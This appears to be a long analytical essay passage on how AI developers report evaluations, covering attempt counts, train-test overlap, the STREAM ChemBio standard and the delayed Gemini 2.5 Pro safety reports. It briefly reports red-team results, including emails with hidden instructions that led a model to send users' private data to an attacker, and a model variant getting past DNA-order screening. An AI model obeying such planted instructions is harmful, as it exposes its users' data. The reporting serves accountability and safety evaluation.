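If all the exercises were equally hard for o3, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce the 59% figure over 12 attempts. If o3 instead solved 59% of the exercises every time and the rest never, its average success rate would be 59%. The published figure is compatible with any average between 7% and 59%. The 12-attempt figure may be the one that matters for an attacker who can retry without limit.

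The confidence intervals need similar care. OpenAI calculated them by repeatedly resampling the model's recorded attempts at each problem, so they reflect variation between attempts but not variation from the choice of problems. The method also doesn't work when all the recorded attempts fail or all succeed, because every resample is then the same and the interval has zero width. On the harder Cyber Range scenario, o3 failed all 30 trials without help, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

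A reproducibility indicator could reveal some of this indirectly, since testing code usually shows the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. But the released code "need not be the same as what is used internally", so a developer could earn that point without disclosing how it got its own numbers.

As a result, a report that describes its capability tests well can score the same on capabilities as one that gives only the numbers. xAI's evidence for Grok 3's capability results was a launch post with scores on public benchmarks, and it earned the same single point as OpenAI's card. Both companies missed the other three capability indicators, so both scored 25%. The index does distinguish companies that publish safety results from those that don't. OpenAI scored 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations, while xAI scored 0% on both. xAI had described some risks and safeguards in a draft policy,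 but the scorers gave no credit because the policy applied only to future models.

### The case for coarse questions

Keeping the questions this simple is reasonable because scoring already takes a lot of work. The 2025 edition needed 2,600 judgements before any discussion with the companies, and Wan and colleagues say the whole edition took a year. OpenAI's card reports more than two dozen tests, and asking about runs, uncertainty, settings, tools and elicitation for each would add more questions for this one company than the entire index now has.

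Simple questions are also easier to apply across companies. Nearly any developer can say whether it published results by the release date. Asking for the number of attempts makes sense for a hacking exercise but not for Chatbot Arena, one of the results xAI reported, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

These arguments are reasons not to audit every test, but they don't rule out requesting a little more disclosure. The index could add an indicator for the number of attempts, the tools and the uncertainty behind a company's five most prominent results, just as it limits its question about training data sources to the five largest. This indicator would have added 26 judgements in 2025, and OpenAI could have supplied most of the information from the card it had already published.

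## Who reports whether test questions were in the training data

None of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index earned the point for reporting train-test overlap, meaning how many test items were in the training data. About a year earlier, a separate audit of 30 models found that nine met a similar requirement. The difference seems to be partly because companies stopped reporting overlap and partly because the two teams asked for different things.

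### What overlap does to a score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a mathematics test, and 30% of the questions were in its training data. At worst, it answered all of those from memory. Its accuracy on the other questions would then be (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 71%. More generally, for a score s and an overlap c,

accuracy on unseen questions ≥ (s − c) / (1 − c)

With 10% overlap, the minimum score on the unseen questions is 78%, and with 60% overlap it is 50%. A reader who doesn't know the overlap can't work out any minimum. It is more useful for the developer to publish the score on the unseen questions separately than to disclose only the overlap.

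*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving GPT-4. OpenAI had reported strong results on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and claimed that there was no contamination, the more common word for overlap. Someone then showed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by differences in difficulty.

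Test questions get into training data when developers scrape web pages that contain published tests or the texts those tests were based on, such as the Wikipedia articles used for the reading test SQuAD. A company may also store questions that outsiders send to its model during testing and train later models on them.

In older machine learning research, whoever designed a test usually also specified the training data and could keep the test questions out of it. Today the developer chooses the training data, often in secret, while somebody else writes the test and often publishes it. When the training data is secret, only the developer can check it for test questions. OpenAI's entry in Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index, for example, doesn't name the sources of o3's licensed data.

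Outsiders can still test a model for signs that it was trained on the test questions. They can give it a test's name and the start of a question to see whether it completes the rest, or check whether it assigns the wording a higher probability than it would unfamiliar text, or whether it has memorised the order of the questions. Zhang and colleagues consider such methods useful for checking a developer's figures but too weak to replace them. A developer can train its model not to reveal what was in its training data, and some methods only detect text that appeared often enough in training.

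### How n-gram matching works

Developers that measure overlap mostly use n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If each token is a whole word and n is 3, the invented test question "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9. How many sheep remain?" starts with the n-grams "A farmer has" and "farmer has 17".

1. Remove the punctuation and capitals, which leaves 12 words.
2. List every run of three words, from "a farmer has" to "many sheep remain". There are 12 − 3 + 1 = 10.
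3. Search the training data for each run. Suppose the data include the sentence "My uncle, a farmer, has 17 sheep and two dogs." Four runs match: "a farmer has", "farmer has 17", "has 17 sheep" and "17 sheep and".
4. Turn the matches into a number. Binary overlap is 1 if anything matches, so here it is 1. What Zhang and colleagues call Jaccard overlap is the share of runs that match, 4/10. Token overlap is the share of words that belong to at least one matching run, 6/12.
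5. Repeat for every question and count how many exceed some threshold. Zhang and colleagues call an overlap "likely" only if token overlap is at least 80% for both the question and its reference answer.

The example is a false alarm. Half the question's words match, but the sentence about the uncle contains neither the question nor the answer. If the training data instead contained "There are 17 sheep on a farm. After nine are sold, how many are left?", the problem would be the same, but no three consecutive words would match. A French translation would also go undetected.

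Training on paraphrased test questions can raise a model's scores a great deal. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model on rephrased test items, which n-gram filters don't catch, and its performance rose to GPT-4's level.

Two developers with identical data could also publish quite different figures if they chose different values of n. With n = 6, the farmer question still matches the sentence about the uncle, but with n = 7 it doesn't. The most common choice is 13, which can't produce a match for a 12-word question. A smaller n catches more partial copies but produces more false alarms.

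Even a correct match needs interpretation. In a test built from comments on news sites, it may only mean that the model was trained on the same news articles. In a law school admission test, it may be a stock phrase such as "which one of the following". The phrase alone doesn't reveal any answers, but it suggests that the model was trained on similar questions.

### Nine of thirty models

Zhang and colleagues audited 30 developers. They took every developer on a public leaderboard for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and added others for their influence. For each developer, they examined the latest flagship model with developer-published results on public language tests from before September 2024. They searched each model's documentation for words such as "contamination" and "overlap" and read the passages they found.

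A model passed if its training data were public, or if its developer had reported overlap between the training data and the public tests it used, in meaningful detail and with a clear description of the method. The team didn't judge the method's quality or require figures for every test. It contacted every developer that failed and offered to count any further information the developer published.

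Nine models passed, four of them because their training data were open: OLMo from the research institute AI2, Pythia from EleutherAI, RedPajama-INCITE from Together AI, and StarCoder 2 from BigCode. Open data makes it possible to measure overlap with test questions, but doesn't mean that anyone has. The developers of the other five had published overlap figures or described how they filtered their data.

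| Developer and model | How it looked for overlap | Tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Three random 50-character strings from each test item | 6 of the 8 it reported |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Runs of 8 tokens, with a separate threshold for each test | 15 |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Runs of 13 tokens | 8 of the 14 it reported |
| Writer, Palmyra X V3 | An n-gram script from the audit team | 27, including all 9 in its published results on the HELM Lite leaderboard |
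| Apple, Apple Intelligence | Removal of training documents that shared runs of 4 to 13 tokens with a test | 12 of 24 |

OpenAI's sampling takes little compute but can miss partial copies. If 30% of the possible 50-character strings in a long question appear in the training data, three random draws will all miss them about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). But OpenAI and Alibaba both removed the items they had flagged and recalculated the scores, which readers need more than the overlap figure.

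Writer, Alibaba and Apple provided enough information only after the team contacted them. The paper's table includes their models in the nine that passed, although the abstract's phrase "three additional models" suggests a total of twelve. Six of the 30 models had therefore passed at first. Of the 21 that still failed, Google had published some analysis of Gemini 1.5 Pro but too little about its method, and the developers of the other 20 had published no analysis.

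A developer could pass even with a large overlap between its training data and the test questions. Writer found overlap on 13 of its 27 tests, including the coding benchmark HumanEval, and published the list.

### From nine to none

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) presented a later version of the paper, *Position*, at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2025. The index team was scoring its thirteen companies that summer, and Wan and colleagues cite the audit as a reason for asking about train-test overlap. The two projects share three authors, Klyman, Bommasani and Liang, so the zero in 2025 didn't come from a rival team with different priorities.

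The difference is partly due to the sample. All thirteen companies except Midjourney had been in the audit, with older models. But the index didn't score any of the four developers with open training data, and Apple declined to take part. Of the developers that had passed the audit, only OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer were in the index.

The index's rule is also much stricter, because it requires a figure for every capability evaluation the company reports. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 would have failed because they left out two of its eight public tests. Alibaba's figures for Qwen2 would also have failed. The company Writer could have made a good case that its figures for Palmyra X V3 met the rule.

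The stricter rule doesn't explain everything, though. For o3, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" and gave no partial figures, so that answer would have failed the audit as well. Meta put its Llama 3.1 analysis in a technical report but published no such report for Llama 4. OpenAI seems to be disclosing less about overlap than it used to, and Meta probably is too. This can't have contributed to the fall in the index's average since 2024, because earlier editions didn't award a point for disclosing overlap.

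### Why a developer might stay silent

Zhang and colleagues don't quote any developer's reasons for not reporting, but they answer several that a developer could give.

The obvious reason for developers not to report how many test questions were in their training data is that the data are secret. To address this, researchers designed a procedure in which outsiders publish the test questions and the matching code, the developer runs the code on its own data, and only the overlap scores for each question leave the company. The outsiders then combine these scores into a figure for the whole test. Almost all the developers the researchers dealt with were willing to share scores for individual questions, provided that the scores didn't identify the questions or the matching text. Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to justify publishing no figure at all.

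Cost is a more serious concern, because a training set can run to several terabytes. Under the procedure, the developer searches its data only once, which limits the cost, and outsiders can then try different ways of combining the results. A company that can afford to train a model on the data can presumably afford to search it.

A developer could also object that nobody agrees on how to measure overlap, and the sheep example shows why. Zhang and colleagues accept this and would let each developer choose its own method and describe it. They compare overlap figures to confidence intervals, which statisticians are expected to publish with their results, and hope that wider reporting will lead to better methods. Until then, readers couldn't safely compare one company's figure with another's. Zhang and colleagues also leave open what counts as training data when a model is trained in several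 stages, which developers may not have settled internally either.

Zhang and colleagues support three ways of designing tests that might make the figure unnecessary, but they see a gap in each. Some test writers keep their questions private, but readers then have to trust whoever holds the test. Some keep adding new questions, but these stop being new when the next model trains on later data. Others embed a "canary string", a unique marker that lets developers filter the test out of their data, but copies of a question circulate without the marker.

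The remaining concern is that a large overlap would be embarrassing. The team prefers the word "overlap" to "contamination" partly because overlap isn't always bad. I agree that it isn't, but I doubt this would reassure the people who market the models.

### Contamination reporting in 2026

The 2026 audit by Angulo and colleagues suggests that evaluation reports still rarely disclose whether test questions were in the training data. They assembled 41 documents, including model reports, papers introducing benchmarks and reports by outside evaluators, and calculated disclosure rates from 38 of them. In each document, two coders took the first capability score in the main text and looked for what the document disclosed about it. Only two of the 38 (5%) fully addressed whether the test items had been in the training data, and another six mentioned the subject without the required detail.

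Model reports disclosed the least of the three kinds of document. Angulo and colleagues attribute this to limited space, since one report covers dozens of evaluations. That explanation is generous, because a developer decides how long its report is and could add an appendix.

The 5% isn't evidence of a decline since 2024, because the sample mixes different kinds of document, and a model report could have scored zero for its first benchmark despite a careful overlap analysis of its tenth. The coders also agreed on only 69% of the documents they scored independently. Still, nothing in the audit suggests that overlap figures have become routine.

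Answers can now reach a model in ways other than overlap. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination, and n-gram matching addresses only the simplest, where the test item itself was in the training data. The model may instead have read the document the question was based on, learned how an event turned out before being asked to predict it, or seen so many similar problems that it can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning. Changing the names and numbers in the sheep problem would test for the last of these.

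The fifth kind happens during the test, when a model with web access looks up the answers or a coding model finds the fix in the project's version history. No analysis of the training data can detect this, so the developer has to say whether the model had web access and whether anyone read the logs. Of the 21 documents where the model had a way to find answers during the test, one fully addressed the problem and seven others mentioned it.

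Not all new reporting standards cover contamination in a way that would change this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for recording evaluation results, has room for it only in a free-text field on limitations, which doesn't count towards a record's completeness score. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with a separate entry for each of the five kinds of contamination. Developers can answer "unknown" if they explain why, but the index gives no point for that answer.

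## Three model reports checked against a detailed reporting standard

The index's nine evaluation indicators leave out how a developer ran its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a reporting standard that deals almost entirely with how tests were run. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

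Two of the eight authors work at METR and two at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks and writes tests for AI models. Tom Reed and Luca Righetti are at GovAI, a research group on AI policy, and Tegan McCaslin is independent. The eighth is Rishi Bommasani of Stanford HAI, who also works on the transparency index. The group started from a checklist Righetti had written in 2024 and revised it using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

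### What the standard requires

STREAM applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, and its criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would reveal or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and details of the human or automated graders |
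| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and other means of getting the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did and under what conditions, or the reason for having no human comparison and an alternative to it |
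| Results interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusions, what would have changed them, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test. Three of the grading criteria are for tests with human graders and three are for tests with automated graders, but none of these six apply to multiple-choice tests. Three of the baseline criteria are for tests that experts have taken, and two are for the rest. A multiple-choice test therefore has 20 applicable criteria if experts have taken it and 19 if they haven't.

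Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller requirement, worth a full point. For answer format, a developer meets the minimum by naming the format. To earn the full point, the developer must also point out any scoring details that readers couldn't guess and justify any departure from the method the test's designers recommend.

McCaslin and colleagues require the information to be in the model report itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. If the paper that introduced a test gives the experts' scores, a developer that only cites the paper gets no credit for them. The index is less strict and accepts links.

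STREAM also sensibly lets a developer withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them in the report. The index has no such exception for its reproducibility points, which a developer loses if it keeps even one test private.

Like the index, though, STREAM covers only reporting. A developer could run a badly flawed test and still comply fully if it published enough for readers to find the flaws.

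### Scoring the reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to three reports published before the standard existed. These were OpenAI's report on o3 (April 16, 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (May 22) and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27, well after the public first got access to the model). They took one report per company and considered only companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these tests to compare. The three reports were therefore among the most detailed of their time, and the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

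For most tests, two of the researchers independently compared the report with every applicable criterion, marked each one satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and gave a reason. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Gemini's report, which did worst, had only one initial reader because time was short. The paper doesn't report how often the two readers agreed. STREAM requires an agreement figure when people grade a test's answers, and the index team has published one for every edition.

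For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned partial or full marks, and for eight of those, at least one earned full marks. None of the three reports met any of the other seven even partly.

The 16 combine the best reporting on any test by any company, and no single test came close to that total. Counting criteria met only partly, OpenAI's best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19.

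The paper may have swapped the numbers of applicable criteria for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's best-reported test was a short-answer version of ProtocolQA, in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Short answers need grading, so 23 criteria should apply. Anthropic's was a selection from LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice biology tests, to which only 20 should apply. If the numbers were swapped, Anthropic met 55% of the criteria and OpenAI 48%, rather than the reverse. Either way, the two are close and Google, at 26%, is well behind.

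Reporting also varied a lot within a single document. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI gave the number of questions (108), explained that it had dropped the multiple-choice format to make the test harder, and described the comparison group of 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. One page earlier, for its long-form questions on creating biological threats, it described the automated grader but did not give the number of questions or any expert scores. Its reporting on that test met 8 of 22 criteria.

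### What all three left out

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven missing items: a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusions.

A sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic's report included results from a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", which covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an operation, or whether a general summary was enough for a good mark. One representative question, with the name of the pathogen blacked out, would have made this clear. OpenAI had published a similarly redacted question in 2024. Publishing one question out of 33 would do little damage to the test, even if later models trained on it, as developers may fear.

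OpenAI discloses more about elicitation in its o3 report than the index requires, but only in general terms. STREAM requires a list of methods for each test, and readers can't tell which methods OpenAI used on which biology questions. For example, the report gives the number of attempts for each hacking exercise but not for the virology test. These details matter because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

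The third omission is perhaps the most serious, because a company that decides what its results mean after seeing them can nearly always find a reassuring interpretation. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither stated what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They would settle for a non-binding, indicative set of results, published in advance, that the company could reinterpret as new information came in.

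The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance from an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found, suggests that safety justifies some of these omissions better than others. It reserves "in-depth evaluation methods" for trusted networks, so companies that did not describe their elicitation were following their own industry's advice. Companies that published no sample questions have a weaker excuse, because the guidance lists examples of test tasks among the information that companies can safely make public, although it allows more secrecy about tasks if the results are worrying. It also reserves detailed interpretation of results for trusted networks, but a company could say what score would have raised the risk rating without teaching anyone how to make a weapon.

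A separate review, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also found the methods and results of many of these tests very opaque. It concluded that concern about dangerous information was unlikely to fully explain this opacity.

### Two models that tied at 59%

All three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. In OpenAI's report, o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at diagnosing failed experiments.

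OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the same two models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Some arithmetic shows why the harder format can reveal a difference. Suppose that each question lists five statements, and that a model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is then

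P(all five right) = q^5

A score of 35% corresponds to a per-statement accuracy (q) of about 0.81, and a score of 44% to about 0.85, so a gain of four percentage points per statement raises the test score by nine points. In the single-answer format, the model only needs to identify one statement confidently, so judging the others better may not raise its score.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling. OpenAI's other results give this some support, since every model it tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. But 59% is a low ceiling, and chance may have played a part too. On a test of 350 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models that both score about 59% is

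√(2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 350) ≈ 0.037

A real gap of up to about seven points could therefore have shown up as a tie. Giving both models the same questions would usually narrow this range. Labelled confidence intervals would have warned readers of this, but OpenAI's report had none for the test. The two comparisons also used slightly different sets of questions, so the format may not explain the whole contrast.

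OpenAI disclosed the format in its report, which specified the "single select multiple choice setting". SecureBio published its recommendation only after that report came out. But OpenAI did not explain that this was the easier setting and might fail to separate good models from better ones, as it did for ProtocolQA.

Google's report had the opposite gaps. It gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from the research literature. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and, allowing for error, may have matched them on the other three. This is much more alarming than an improvement over earlier Gemini models. However, one of the six comparisons is skewed because the virology experts took the harder version of the test and Gemini took the easier one,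 as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a caption.

### The same three companies in the index

The index's 2025 edition scored the same three models, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index total (of 100) | 35 | 46 | 41 |
| Index evaluation points (of 9) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Criteria met by best-reported test under STREAM | 11 of 20 | 11 of 23 | 5 of 19 |
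| Human comparison for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |

The companies rank in much the same order on the evaluation points as in the STREAM results, with OpenAI and Anthropic close together and Google behind. Google is six points ahead of OpenAI on the index total, but most of that total concerns other subjects.

Google's only evaluation point in the index was for capabilities. It got none for risk results, although it had published scores on several chemical and biological tests. Unlike the index, STREAM gives credit for partial answers, and its scores don't depend on the publication date or on whether other risks are covered. A company in Google's position can therefore get some credit under STREAM for the same tests that earn nothing in the index.

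OpenAI and Anthropic earned the same four points on the index's evaluation indicators, so those scores don't show how their reports differ. STREAM can show differences for each test, but it doesn't require developers to release code and has no criterion for train-test overlap. The index awards points for both, so a report could earn full marks under STREAM and still miss them.

This comparison is weak evidence because it involves only three companies, and their order could match by chance. All three researchers had helped write the standard they were applying, so they were unlikely to question its criteria. They also looked only at benchmarks on one kind of risk, which left out Anthropic's controlled trial of how much Claude helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. That trial may be stronger evidence than any question-and-answer test. OpenAI's report might have done better on hacking,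 where the company described its attempts and tools more fully.

### Reports since then

McCaslin and colleagues intended to keep revising STREAM, but version 1 still seems to be current. Published STREAM scores for 2026 reports are hard to find, but the reports themselves show which gaps developers have begun to fill.

In its report on GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes the virology test much as it had a year earlier, with 350 questions from SecureBio. It calls the test multiple choice but doesn't specify in the text whether the model must pick one answer or all the correct ones. The human comparison has changed from an average of 40% to a median of 22.1%, which suggests a move to the harder format, but readers can't be sure. If OpenAI kept the easier format and changed only the human figure, the comparison would overstate how well its models do against experts. OpenAI still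 describes elicitation only in general terms.

Other parts of the report come closer to what STREAM requires. For a newer test of 156 troubleshooting questions, OpenAI describes the scientists who wrote them, the independent review and the 12 experts who took the test. It also gives an indicative threshold of 36.4%, which is the 80th percentile score among those experts. For one of the older tests, it gives two sets of scores, one of which counts every refusal as a success so that refusals don't make the model look less capable than it is. For a biochemistry test, OpenAI had decided beforehand that an increase of 30% over the previous model would call for further investigation, and the increase was 1.35 points. This doesn't prove that STREAM influenced OpenAI, which may have been improving its reports anyway. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that model reports were becoming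 more detailed.

The fullest account of GPT-5.5's virology result is a report by SecureBio, an outside tester. SecureBio explains that the model must select all the correct answers, and gives the number of questions (322), runs (at least ten) and refusals (none), along with a score of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. The model outperformed every expert who had taken the test, though SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions. The 0.3-point margin of error presumably reflects variation between runs and not the choice of questions, which alone would add a standard error of nearly three points. Without the explanation of the format, a reader could compare this 52% with the 59% in the o3 report and conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse at virology.

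Two SecureBio researchers co-wrote STREAM, but SecureBio names a different standard, AEF-1, in its statement of principles. It developed AEF-1 with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers. Under its principles, SecureBio discloses the tools and settings it used, which versions of the model it could test and for how long, and whether the developer paid. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. These principles cover the contractual terms that are in the index's criteria and were missing from OpenAI's o3 report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is Canadian government guidance that likewise calls on evaluators to state what a test is for and to document its metrics, data and procedures.

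SecureBio has also continued to test more than one version of a model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both a release candidate and a "railfree" variant. The railfree variant found a way past certain systems for screening synthetic DNA orders, which readers would not have learned from the release candidate's results alone.

OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.5 summarises SecureBio's work in a few paragraphs and omits the virology score, the answer format and the number of runs. OpenAI would get no credit for those details under STREAM's single-document rule.

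## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the timing of safety reports

A model report can meet every STREAM criterion and still come out weeks after people start using the model. The transparency index asks for results "concurrent with release", but companies can disagree about when a release happens. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025. It published a short model card three weeks later and a full technical report in June, when it stopped calling the model a preview.

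### What Google had promised

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares Google's conduct with three public pledges it had by then made about reporting. In one, made at the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. In another, made in October 2023, Google committed to a G7 code of conduct that calls on developers to report their systems' capabilities and limitations publicly.

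The third pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google promised to be publicly transparent about its safety evaluations and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. Companies could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit didn't justify disclosure.

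None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline. The White House pledge came closest because it applied to public releases, but a preview may not count as one.

### Twelve weeks of documents

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | The model, with benchmark results but no model card | 0 |
| April 16 | A seven-page model card with no results on dangerous capabilities | 22 |
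| May 9 | An updated card with results on dangerous capabilities | 45 |
| By June 18 | The technical report | 85 |
| June 27 | An updated card for the final version | 94 |

On April 2, Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed two weeks later. It compares the model with five rivals on twelve capability benchmarks and states how many attempts the model got. On dangerous capabilities, it says only that Google's evaluations included tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks, and that a report on such tests was "coming soon".

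The card does give five results from automated safety tests, but only as differences from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, violations of safety policy in text conversations were 3.6 percentage points lower. That could be a large improvement, from 4% to 0.4%, or a small one, from 40% to 36.4%.

Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* of May 9 is much more informative. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but none of the critical levels. The March version had solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges on one benchmark. In response, Google was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. People had been able to use the model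 for up to six weeks before Google published this information.

The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, added actual violation rates. When Google used other Gemini models to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically, the attacks produced violations of Google's dangerous-content policy 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also tested whether instructions hidden in an email could trick the model into sending a user's private information to an attacker. The most successful type of attack worked in 63.8% of 500 scenarios. That was a lower rate than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it would have mattered to a business that had connected the preview to its email in April.

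The automated safety results also changed from one document to the next:

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | April card (March version) | May card (March version) | June report (later version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| Violations, other languages | −2.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Violations, questions about images | −4.2 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +14.8 |

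The first two columns describe the same model. Google explained in May that it had improved its tests, so the results weren't comparable with those in earlier cards, and it gave a similar warning in June. It's good that Google improved the tests and said so. But someone who reads that violations on images went from 4.2 points better than the old model to 1.8 points worse can't tell how much of this came from the model and how much from the tests. (Google said it had reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.)

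### Was the preview a release?

Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called it "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report when it made the final version fully available, and that it would do so once per model family. By that standard Google was on time, since the final version came out on June 17 and the technical report was online by the next day.

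This policy has some merit. Google replaced the March version in May and again in June, so a long report on each version would soon have been out of date. A company can also use a preview to find problems its own staff have missed.

But Google's labels are a poor guide to who could use the model. Google called the March version "Preview" in its April card, then renamed it "Experimental" in the May card to distinguish it from a newer preview. During this period, the public could use the model through Google's AI Studio, and Google was making it widely available to American college students and advertising it as better than competitors' finished products. Since Google was willing to compare the model with rivals on mathematics and coding, it should also have reported some safety results.

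The policy also lets a company avoid reporting altogether by never declaring a model final. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's reports, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the April card "meager" and offered two possible explanations for the missing results. One was that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the launch, or even by mid-April. The other was that it had finished testing but now withheld results until a model was available to all users.

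The documents don't show which is right. The April card says that Google ran its evaluations "prior to release" and lists the Frontier Safety Framework tests among them. The May card omits those words from the same sentence. Google's April 2 statement to a journalist mentioned two kinds of testing before release, development evaluations and assurance evaluations (internal tests by staff outside the development team), but not the framework tests. Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. A company might well rely on that reasoning if it launched a model before completing the new tests. Still, Google may just have edited the sentence and given the journalist an incomplete list.

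Bankston also worried that one report per family would miss differences between versions. The hacking results partly support this. The March version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and the version in the June report solved 6. Some of that gain may come from the number of attempts. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and the June figure is based on 30 to 50 attempts at each. Google did retest the later versions, at least on hacking, rather than rely on one set of results for the whole family.

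In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK (2025), an activist group, organised and published the letter. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that the launch "sets a dangerous precedent", as TIME reported. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reports that they demanded that Google define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of testing.

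Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5. In April it hadn't answered when Fortune asked whether that institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. The lawmakers' complaint about disclosing outside testing looks stronger than their complaint about timing, because Google had specifically promised in Seoul to explain the role of outsiders. It is also hard to argue that a government tester's name was a commercial secret, particularly since Google disclosed it five months later.

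### How the index scored Google

The index team scored Gemini 2.5 Pro in the summer of 2025, when most of these documents were already public. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google's answers and the scorers' reasons.

| Indicator | Google's answer | Score and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 44. Capabilities: evaluation | More than a dozen benchmark results | 1: many relevant evaluations |
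| 45. Capabilities: external reproducibility | A link to safety guidelines | 0: nothing that would let outsiders repeat the tests |
| 46. Train-test overlap | An account of how it removed test questions from the training data | 0: no figure for the overlap |
| 47. Risks: list | Six kinds of harmful content and four severe risks | 1 |
| 48. Risks: evaluation | Summaries of its safety tests and references to the card and technical report | 0: no precise results for most of the listed risks |
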